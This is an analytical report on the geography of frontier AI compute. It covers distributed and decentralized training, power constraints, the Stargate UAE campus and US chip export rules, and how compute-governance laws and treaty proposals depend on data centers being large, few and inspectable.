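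A large campus can still handle very big training runs by itself. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that Fairwater Atlanta, the largest data center in December 2025, could then complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Abilene now has more compute. If its chips averaged 30 percent of their peak speed, they could complete about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the size of the Grok 4 run. A company might still split a smaller run between sites if it needed most of the campus for other work.

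### Reinforcement learning and inference spread more easily

The 10-gigawatt example covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI chose it as a hard case. It expects developers would use much of such a cluster for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data, which are both easier to divide among sites.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, such as math questions, and a program scores the answers. The training chips then adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers usually takes more chip time than adjusting the model.

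The chips that generate attempts need a recent copy of the model and a way to send back their answers, which are text, but they don't need to exchange gradients. The copy can be slightly out of date, often by two to five updates, so these chips can keep working while a new version is being sent. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take about 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

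Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 computers contributed, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the model. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though they can't tell whether decentralization was the cause.

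If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, developers will have less need to keep a training run on one campus. But Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warned in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that reinforcement learning was still poorly understood, so future methods may need more communication than today's.

Inference is even easier to spread out. Each request is separate, so a developer can run copies of a trained model in many data centers without synchronizing them. A company short of power at its main campus could therefore move inference elsewhere and use the freed capacity for pretraining. For a company like OpenAI, which used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, this could postpone the need to split a training run.

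### Why do developers still want large campuses?

A single campus is simpler to build and run than several distant sites. Long fiber connections add points of failure, and engineers have to schedule work and save progress across all the sites. The developer also has to find skilled workers and get permits in many places.

A single campus also allows a wider choice of training methods, because any method that works across distant sites works on one campus too, but not every method that works on one campus works across distant sites. If researchers discover a better training method that needs constant communication, a company with 23 medium-sized sites might not be able to use it. Transformer points out that AI companies keep trying to build giant data centers despite the difficulty of powering them, which suggests that they expect to lose something by splitting training across sites.

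Using several sites helps mostly because of constraints on the grid. A utility may hesitate to build expensive lines for one enormous customer that could go bankrupt, while a smaller data center would be easier to replace if it failed. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt campus could need more than one. A company that has already linked several sites can also keep adding new ones after the original locations run out of power.

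Epoch AI expects developers to get as much power as they can at each site and to split training across sites only when they have no better option. It expects clusters of more than 10 gigawatts to be spread over several sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. It doesn't give a firm threshold between one and ten gigawatts at which developers would start to split training, but it thinks single sites will probably reach several gigawatts first.

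So far, developers have followed that path. Colossus 2 has about 1.7 gigawatts of total facility power, including its IT power and a typical allowance for cooling and electrical losses. If the power record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 10 gigawatts in early 2029, though transmission limits could stop that growth sooner.

On-site power could delay the spread of training over distant sites, because a developer that can build a multi-gigawatt gas plant beside its data center has less need for a dozen grid connections. Some companies may still end up with several large campuses, each with its own generators, linked by fiber.

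Each campus would still be large if a run were split among several of them. Most sites in the 10-gigawatt example have between 300 and 600 megawatts, comparable to the largest data centers operating in 2025. They would still need substations, cooling equipment and, in this example, thousands of kilometers of new fiber, which all affect how easily outsiders could find them. Splitting the run would matter more for rules that count compute at each site separately.

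### How large are decentralized runs?

Decentralized projects face much tighter technical limits than companies with their own fiber. A typical home internet connection can upload about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 at that speed with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

Low-communication methods make it possible to spread smaller training runs over distant sites. For INTELLECT-1, contributors trained independently for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. It performed about as well as a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute, so decentralization doesn't seem to have wasted most of the compute.

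As of December 2025, the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that this was roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the largest frontier runs. The largest active network it found was Templar, run by the startup Covenant AI, which was training a 72-billion-parameter model. A paper on that model, Covenant-72B, has since appeared.

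Templar's network was about 300 times slower than Fairwater Atlanta. If Templar's chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes for Fairwater, the network had the equivalent of about 1,500 H100s. They would draw around 1.5 megawatts, less than a single large gas engine produces at a self-powered site.

However, the compute used in decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

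Epoch AI doubts that they can keep up that pace for long enough. Low bandwidth is no longer its main concern, because projects have yet to combine many of the available methods for reducing communication. The larger problem is persuading enough people to contribute chips. Two earlier networks give a sense of the possible scale:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. An AI network of that speed could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training run.
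- The Bitcoin network has roughly $30 billion of equipment. That much money could pay for about a gigawatt of AI data centers, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The upper end would take them past the frontier runs of 2025, but only if people invested in AI networks as heavily as they have in Bitcoin. A network of volunteers' spare computers would be closer to the Folding@home figure.

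Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The largest companies can adopt the same methods and have far more chips. Decentralized developers would also need extra compute to match a frontier model, because compressing updates and synchronizing less often both reduce the model's quality somewhat.

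## Is frontier compute moving abroad?

A company that can't get enough power in the United States could build abroad, but few have done so at frontier scale. The most ambitious foreign project for American AI companies, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had finished its first two buildings by December 2026 but wasn't running yet.

Only about 18 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. American companies own only part of that share, because foreign companies and governments also buy chips. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers together seemed to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. They knew of no major AI sites operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

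Some analysts expected a larger shift. In 2024, the Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote that American AI firms were increasingly looking abroad for energy. Scala, a US-owned data center company, had just proposed a 5-gigawatt campus in Brazil to serve demand that the American grid couldn't meet. But IFP also thought on-site power was the most practical way to build quickly in the United States, and many developers have since chosen it.

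Moving abroad doesn't usually shorten the wait for a grid connection either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list typical waits of five to seven years in the United Kingdom, more than five around Tokyo, three to five in Spain, and under three in Italy and Malaysia. They put the wait in the United States as a whole at one to three years. Waits are much longer in parts of the country, but a developer facing a long wait in Virginia can try another state, such as Texas, before looking abroad.

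The largest foreign projects are still mostly plans. Several of these figures cover all types of data centers, so the AI share is smaller.

| Location | Operating | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | None (200 MW built but not yet running) | 5 GW in total |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | No firm figure | 1.9 GW by 2030, 6.6 GW by 2034 |
| Nordic countries | About 1.3 GW in 2025, all types | Includes 230 MW in Norway and 750 MW in Sweden |
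| Quebec, Canada | About 190 MW, all types | Could reach about 1 GW by 2035 |
| Johor, Malaysia | Part of the 5.8 GW at right | 5.8 GW in mid-2025, all types, including operating sites |

### Stargate UAE

The US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the work with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of the UAE's president, controls G42.

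The first phase of the UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, G42's data center company, Khazna, has finished two buildings that will provide the first 200 megawatts. Engineers are now testing the equipment before the site opens. The two buildings represent 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, another emirate.

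Electricity is part of the UAE's appeal. Officials there can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, whereas an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this makes a typical UAE project only two months faster than an American one. That advantage is too small to explain a $30 billion project on its own.

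The UAE's money and ambitions seem to matter more than its electricity. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes the campus as central to the country's effort to become an AI power and depend less on oil. The plan also involves local demand, as Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to serve every government agency and commercial institution in the country. Microsoft is doing more than buying electricity there, having paid $1.5 billion for a stake in G42 in 2024 and gotten a seat on its board.

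### How the UAE got access to chips

Besides money, the UAE needed permission from the United States, which controls exports of Nvidia's best chips. In return for access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department gave the first large approval, allowing G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) calls the sales a core part of the Trump administration's "compute diplomacy". If these chips performed like the GB200s at Colossus 2, 35,000 of them would provide about 88,000 H100-equivalents. They would need roughly 76 megawatts of IT power, less than half of what the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi can supply.

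It isn't clear how many of those chips have arrived. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, write that war and infighting had stalled exports before Washington relaxed its rules in July 2026.

The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on July 10. It lets these buyers receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license:

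- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- **G42 and its cloud company, Core42**, until April 6, 2027. To keep their approval after that, they must become US companies or apply again.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their approval has no end date.

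Everyone else in the UAE must still get a license or be on the approved list. The exemption applies only if both the final recipient and every end user are approved, so G42 can't use it to pass chips to an unapproved customer. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses chip exports, keeps an officer in the UAE to help monitor trade in sensitive technology.

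*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the rule doesn't define what it means for G42 to "become" a US company. A new American headquarters would be a much smaller change than American ownership. The firm also says that some UAE companies have already adopted stricter physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against diversion to meet the terms of earlier approvals. It expects the United States to use the UAE rule as a model for other Gulf countries.

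BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. Access to chips, and therefore the location of some frontier compute, can depend on a military alliance unrelated to electricity.

### The war with Iran

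The war began in February 2026 with US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the Stargate UAE campus and showed its supposed location on a map. The campus is near an air base that hosts American troops, and the base has been attacked.

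Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE will probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of the single 10-square-mile campus it had planned. Officials are considering adding air defenses, using blast-resistant concrete, and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. The first phase is likely to stay where it is, with added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

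If the UAE goes ahead with these changes, it will spread out its compute to protect it from missiles, not because of a power shortage. Inspectors would then have more sites to visit, and some might not be visible to satellites.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war could affect the value of a data center in the UAE. They started from the UAE's 3.5 percent lead over the United States and considered a short war and a prolonged one.

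| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding IT equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of the upfront cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

After a prolonged war, the UAE would fall from first to sixth among the ten countries in the model. If a delay causes the same loss in the UAE as in the United States, a six-month delay accounts for about 3.5 of the 5.2 percentage points lost in a short war, and a year's delay accounts for about 5.4 of the 11.3 points lost in a prolonged one. Insurance and construction costs cause the rest, so faster power couldn't make up for the whole loss.

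Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider these results highly uncertain, and insurance could cost much more than they assumed. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting started, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If that was a yearly price, insuring an entire site would have cost five times as much as in the prolonged scenario. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner might insure only part of a site.

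The war doesn't seem to have caused a long delay to the first phase of Stargate UAE. The first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, and the buildings were ready for testing in December. The other 4.8 gigawatts are much less certain, since the UAE may still be deciding where to put them.

### What draws projects to other countries?

As in the UAE, the Saudi state sets most of the goals and provides much of the money. Its sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025, and a Saudi infrastructure fund has since agreed to a financing framework worth up to $1.2 billion for about 250 megawatts of capacity. That capacity is a better guide to the near future than Humain's target of 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, which is about 26 times larger.

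Power is the clearest attraction in the Nordic countries, which have plenty of renewable electricity and a cool climate. OpenAI and its partners have announced Stargate Norway, a 230-megawatt site that would run on renewable power. The investment firm Brookfield plans a 750-megawatt campus in Strängnäs, Sweden. Both are large by European standards, but even the Swedish campus would have less capacity than Abilene already has.

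Quebec also has cheap hydropower, but its state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, limits how much data centers can use. In 2024 it largely stopped offering power to large new ones. It has since proposed charging data centers about 13 Canadian cents (around 9 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, roughly double what other large industrial customers pay. A frontier developer could easily pay that, since it is not far above the 7.5 US cents that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for an American site. The limited supply is a bigger obstacle, because data centers already use about 190 of the 200 megawatts that Hydro-Québec has set aside for them.

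Developers are unlikely to choose India for fast access to power. The data center company Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Transmission lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, and disputes over land can add years. Companies that build there probably have other reasons, such as low construction costs, a huge number of potential customers, or rules about keeping data in the country.

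Malaysia's data center boom comes partly from limits in Singapore, not the United States. Singapore restricted construction, so companies built across the strait in Johor. Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, have each committed more than $2 billion to Malaysia. Concerns about water and power have since led Malaysia to pause new data centers that aren't for AI.

Developers who build abroad to escape electricity limits can face the same limits there. In Ireland, data centers used 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, and regulators had already stopped approving new connections around Dublin. Regulators began approving them again in December 2025, but a new data center must have enough generators or batteries on site to meet its full demand.

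### China has the power but not the chips

If electricity alone determined where companies build frontier compute, China would probably have the most. It generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it could plausibly make.

China can't make nearly enough chips. It produced an estimated 1 to 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and is projected to produce 1 to 2 percent as much in 2026. These figures count chips designed by American companies as American, even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

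In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger had about 18 percent as much IT power at the time, so its less efficient chips explain much of the gap. Colossus 2 has grown since then. To match it now with the same mix of chips, Huawei would need about 3.1 gigawatts of IT power and 18 times as many chips as it has at Horinger. China could probably supply the electricity for such a site much sooner than Huawei could supply the chips.

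US export controls cause part of the chip shortage by limiting which chips Chinese companies can buy and which tools they can use to make their own. The United States has loosened some of these limits. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), officials now review certain chip exports to China case by case instead of refusing them by default.

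Cheap, plentiful power can attract frontier compute only to places that can also get the chips. The UAE would be in a similar position to China if Washington had refused to supply it with chips. Where chips are available, as in the United States, access to power still strongly influences which sites companies choose.

### Who can govern a foreign site?

Three governments can have authority over a data center abroad: those of the country it is in, the owner's home country, and the country that licenses its chips. An Emirati company, G42, is building Stargate UAE in the Emirates, so the clearest source of American authority over it is the power to license its chips.

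As the host country, the UAE has physical control of the site and can inspect it, tax it, require local partners, or order it to close. It may have less influence over the models, because the developer can stop providing updates and the site will need new chips from abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still think that a country with even a small share of the world's compute could cause real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. They compare this to the power of oil exporters.

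A country can regulate a company based there, whether the company owns the site or is a developer using it. For example, Congress could require OpenAI to report a large training run no matter where it took place. But American officials would need the UAE's permission to enter the building, and an American court order might conflict with Emirati law. The United States has less direct authority over G42, so the meaning of "becoming a US company" matters. If G42 came under American ownership and management, Washington could regulate the company itself as well as its chip purchases.

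The country that licenses the chips can set conditions before they ship. American export rules also cover later transfers to other countries or to new users within the same country. Some of these rules depend on who the buyer is rather than where it operates. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that a company based in China, or a foreign company with a Chinese parent, needs a license for advanced chips even for a data center outside China.

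The United States loses some of this leverage once the chips arrive. It can punish a company that breaks the rules, but it can't easily take back tens of thousands of chips from a foreign country. It can still refuse to supply more, in which case the site would keep running but gradually fall behind.

### Does building abroad weaken US control?

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that they extend American influence. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that only the United States can supply advanced chips in large numbers, so it can ask for concessions in return. Supporters have in mind concessions like the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China.

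They also worry that countries will turn to China if the United States refuses to sell. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that earlier controls gave up influence over AI in the Middle East to China, which could use its technology there for surveillance. The Trump administration made a similar argument when it scrapped the previous administration's rules. For now, though, China's chip shortage limits how much it could offer the Gulf. Core42 thinks the July rule will improve security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), but the company benefits directly from it.

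Critics doubt that the UAE can keep American technology away from China. According to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud had operations in the UAE in 2025, and a source described organized smuggling of AI chips to China through countries including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese companies may not need to move the chips to use them. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that critics think China could end up renting G42's computing power.

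Others object to what the United States gives up. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* quotes Senate Democrats who said that the Gulf deals would deprive American developers of scarce chips. IFP argued in 2024 that if companies trained the most powerful models abroad, the United States would have less oversight of their development and American intelligence agencies would be less able to protect the sites from theft.

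Whether the deal benefits the United States depends partly on what would happen without it. If the chips would otherwise go to Texas, sending them to Abu Dhabi gives another government physical control over them and exposes them to missile attacks. If the UAE would otherwise build with Chinese technology, the deal gives Washington some authority over a site where it would have had almost none. The first case seems more likely for the next few years, because American companies want more chips and China has few to spare.

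The July rule also weakened one source of American leverage. When every large shipment needs a license, officials can check whether the buyer has kept its promises before approving the next one. Approved companies no longer face that check. For G42 and Core42, the April 2027 deadline gives Washington another chance to demand something in return, but Leber and colleagues think it is unclear what the United States received for the July changes.

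### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid and national land-use rules by putting data centers in space, where solar panels can get nearly constant sunlight. The hardware has been tiny so far. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a test satellite with a single Nvidia H100, while the Abilene data center has the equivalent of about a million H100s. Orbital data centers would still be subject to government authority, because under the Outer Space Treaty the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it.

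## What do proposals to govern compute assume about where it is?

Existing AI laws mostly regulate companies and models, so they apply in much the same way wherever the chips are. Location matters more for checking that a company is following the rules, because inspectors need a building to visit and permission to enter it.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled researchers because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate its supply chain.

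Compute is detectable because training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which need a big building and a lot of power and cooling. Of the four properties, this one depends most on geography. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute could become harder to detect if training across many data centers became practical. So far, the growth of individual sites has made it easier to detect. Sastry and colleagues' example of an AI supercomputer was an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which needed just over 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Colossus 2 now has almost 50 times as much IT power. But detecting a data center doesn't show which models it is running.

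Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two companies also can't use the full capacity of the same chip at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. This is true everywhere, but location affects who can cut off access. A government can order a data center on its own territory to cut off a customer, but it has much less power over data centers abroad.

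Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is. Ten thousand H100s have the same capacity in Texas as in Abu Dhabi. Location matters only because inspectors need access to count the chips, and because a regulator has to add up the chips at every site that contributes to a training run.

Supply chain concentration depends least on where data centers are. A developer that moves a project from Virginia to Texas, or to another country, still needs chips that TSMC made using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

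### Five assumptions about data centers

When people describe compute as "concentrated", they may be making several different assumptions about data centers. Any of them can be wrong while the others are right:

- **Sites are large enough to see.** Splitting a huge training run doesn't necessarily change this, since the 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example would still be large.
- **There are only a few sites.** Inspectors could regularly visit dozens of campuses, but not tens of thousands of server rooms. This assumption is more accurate for frontier training than for AI compute in general.
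- **One site holds a whole training run.** Microsoft linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses so that it could train one model at both.
- **The host government cooperates.** Stargate UAE is easy to find, but foreign inspectors would need Emirati permission to enter.
- **Someone can shut the site down.** This takes both legal authority and physical access. Closing one site may also not stop a run that uses several, since methods like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo let the remaining chips continue.

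### Rules for models and developers

The EU AI Act regulates models through the companies that provide them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act covers models offered in the EU, even those trained in Texas, but Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, considers enforcement against American firms weak.

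California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Both laws count the total computation behind a model, so a developer can't get below the threshold by dividing the work among sites. The run in the 10-gigawatt example would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 5,000 times the European threshold and 500 times the Californian one, whether the developer used one campus or 23.

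Regulators have to rely on what developers tell them about training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check these reports. A regulator that doubts a figure would need to examine the company's records or chips, and chips in another country would be harder to reach.

### A rule for clusters

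President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required companies to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second.

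The threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 101,000 H100s, which would draw about 100 megawatts at 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips. The chip count uses a speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each H100, the figure given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

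The order didn't specify a precision, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit. At 8-bit precision, about 51,000 chips and 50 megawatts would be enough to reach the threshold. Huawei's data center at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would be above the threshold at 8-bit precision but below it at 16-bit.

| Site | Multiple of the threshold, 16-bit | Multiple of the threshold, 8-bit |
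|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 3 | 6 |
| 800 MW | 8 | 16 |
| Stargate Abilene | 10 | 20 |

The 23 sites in the 10-gigawatt example, at 300 to 800 megawatts each, would all have been well above the threshold, so splitting the run among them would not have exempted any from reporting. To keep every site below even the higher figure of 100 megawatts, the developer would have needed more than 100 sites. With 23 sites, the government would have received 23 separate cluster reports, but the clause didn't require any of them to describe the whole system. The order's other requirement, to report large training runs, could have filled that gap if the developer complied.

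A broader definition of a cluster would also help. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any compute that works as a single system, even if the parts are far apart. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or networked to work on the same job.

Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses would have been separate clusters under the executive order, but under the draft treaty they would be one cluster when they train the same model. The treaty's definition would also cover Google's training test across four US regions, because the chips were working on the same job, even though the connections between regions were slower than 25 gigabits per second. This definition is harder to apply because officials need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

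Some binding rules do apply based on how much power a data center uses, but for a different purpose. The large-load process that Texas adopted in 2026 covers sites of 75 megawatts or more. That cutoff falls within the range of 50 to 100 megawatts implied by the executive order's threshold. The process gives officials a list of planned sites, but it is meant to protect the grid, not to show which chips a site will hold or which models it will train.

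### Inspecting a sample of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring individual chips. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and an international directory would list every chip's owner. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips at the data center or at a neutral site.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a forbidden training run of roughly 10^26 FLOP. Around 4 percent of its chips would then hold evidence of the run. Shavit calculates that about 60 random chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of those chips. That chance is the same whether the 4,000 chips are in one building or forty, although more buildings would mean more travel.

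Several companies could each contribute a small share of their chips to the run, so inspectors would have to treat all the owners' chips as a single pool. Catching the same run in a pool of ten million chips would take about 6,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year to detect runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world on chips three times as fast. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

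This system would therefore still work if training were distributed, but it could fail if the directory were incomplete. It also depends on the inspected companies or countries continuing to consent. If a government stopped cooperating, it would attract suspicion, but inspectors would lose access.

### Treaties that would limit training

Several proposals go further and would ban the largest training runs. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) recommends capping training runs worldwide at 10^24 FLOP, with larger runs allowed only at a single international laboratory. Miotti argues that governments can intervene partly because compute is expensive and "physically concentrated". The plan also includes a "kill switch", a system for regulators to quickly halt AI development or withdraw a model. Regulators would hold drills to measure how long it takes to stop a training run. If a run used sites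 in three countries, a realistic drill would have to include all three.

*A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and coauthors, has a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP and adds limits on computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the plan's thresholds with those of other proposals.

Aguirre also proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP and a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. The executive order applies the second number to a data center's computing power, whereas Aguirre uses it to limit how fast an AI system can run. The countries where training takes place would enforce the rules. Aguirre wants an international agreement because companies can often avoid a local ban by moving.

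Under this plan, chipmakers would help with enforcement, for example by building chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips. This could limit the size of a cluster, but it assumes that large-scale training needs very fast connections between chips. Training methods that need less communication could weaken the limit.

The thresholds in these rules and proposals differ greatly. The power figures below are based on the H100's 16-bit speed and 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips.

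| Rule or proposal | What it regulates | Oversight begins at | Ban begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| SB 53 | Developers | 10^26 FLOP | – |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training runs and clusters | 10^26 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second (100 MW) | – |
| Shavit | Chips | Governments would choose | Governments would choose |
| *Taking control* | Training runs | Below the cap | 10^24 FLOP |
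| *A Narrow Path* | Training runs and computing speed | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second (0.1 MW) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP per second (10 MW) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training runs and running AI systems | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second (1 MW) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second (100 MW) |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs and clusters | 10^22 FLOP; 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second (0.016 MW) | 10^24 FLOP |

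The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has by far the lowest cluster threshold, at 16 H100-equivalents. The executive order's threshold was about 6,300 times higher. A single rack at Abilene would exceed the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

A rule for such small clusters can't assume they are visible from outside. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Even for uses that large, they write, inspectors would have to check known data centers and rule out hidden sites and large collections of chips spread over many places.

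### A treaty could require compute to be concentrated

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit the number of sites, rather than just assuming there will be few. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the threshold into declared facilities. They couldn't use so many locations that monitoring became impractical, and a technical body could order them to consolidate further. Each site would have to be accessible to inspectors, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips.

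Scarce electricity would make this harder, because a facility would need spare power for all the chips it took in and kept running. The proposal acknowledges that countries might need to build more data center capacity first. That could mean a long wait for a grid connection. The ban on large training runs would free some power at existing campuses, and owners could leave some chips switched off. Even so, 120 days looks optimistic for clusters that need to keep running.

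Concentrating chips would also make them easier to shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. Of the eight proposals they compare, only the one by Scher and colleagues requires countries to move chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and they note that legal, commercial or sovereignty problems could get in the way before technical ones do.

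### Which assumptions matter most?

The proposals rely on different assumptions about data centers:

| Rule or proposal | Large sites | Few sites | Whole run at one site | Cooperative host | Site can be shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order's cluster clause | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shavit | No | No | No | Yes | No |
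| *Taking control* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No | No | Partly | Yes | Through the chips |
| Scher and colleagues | No | Would require it | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the executive order's cluster clause clearly depends on one site holding a whole training run, and a broader definition of a cluster could fix that. If power shortages lead American developers to link several large campuses within the United States, most of these rules could still work. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, but one government would still have authority over all of them.

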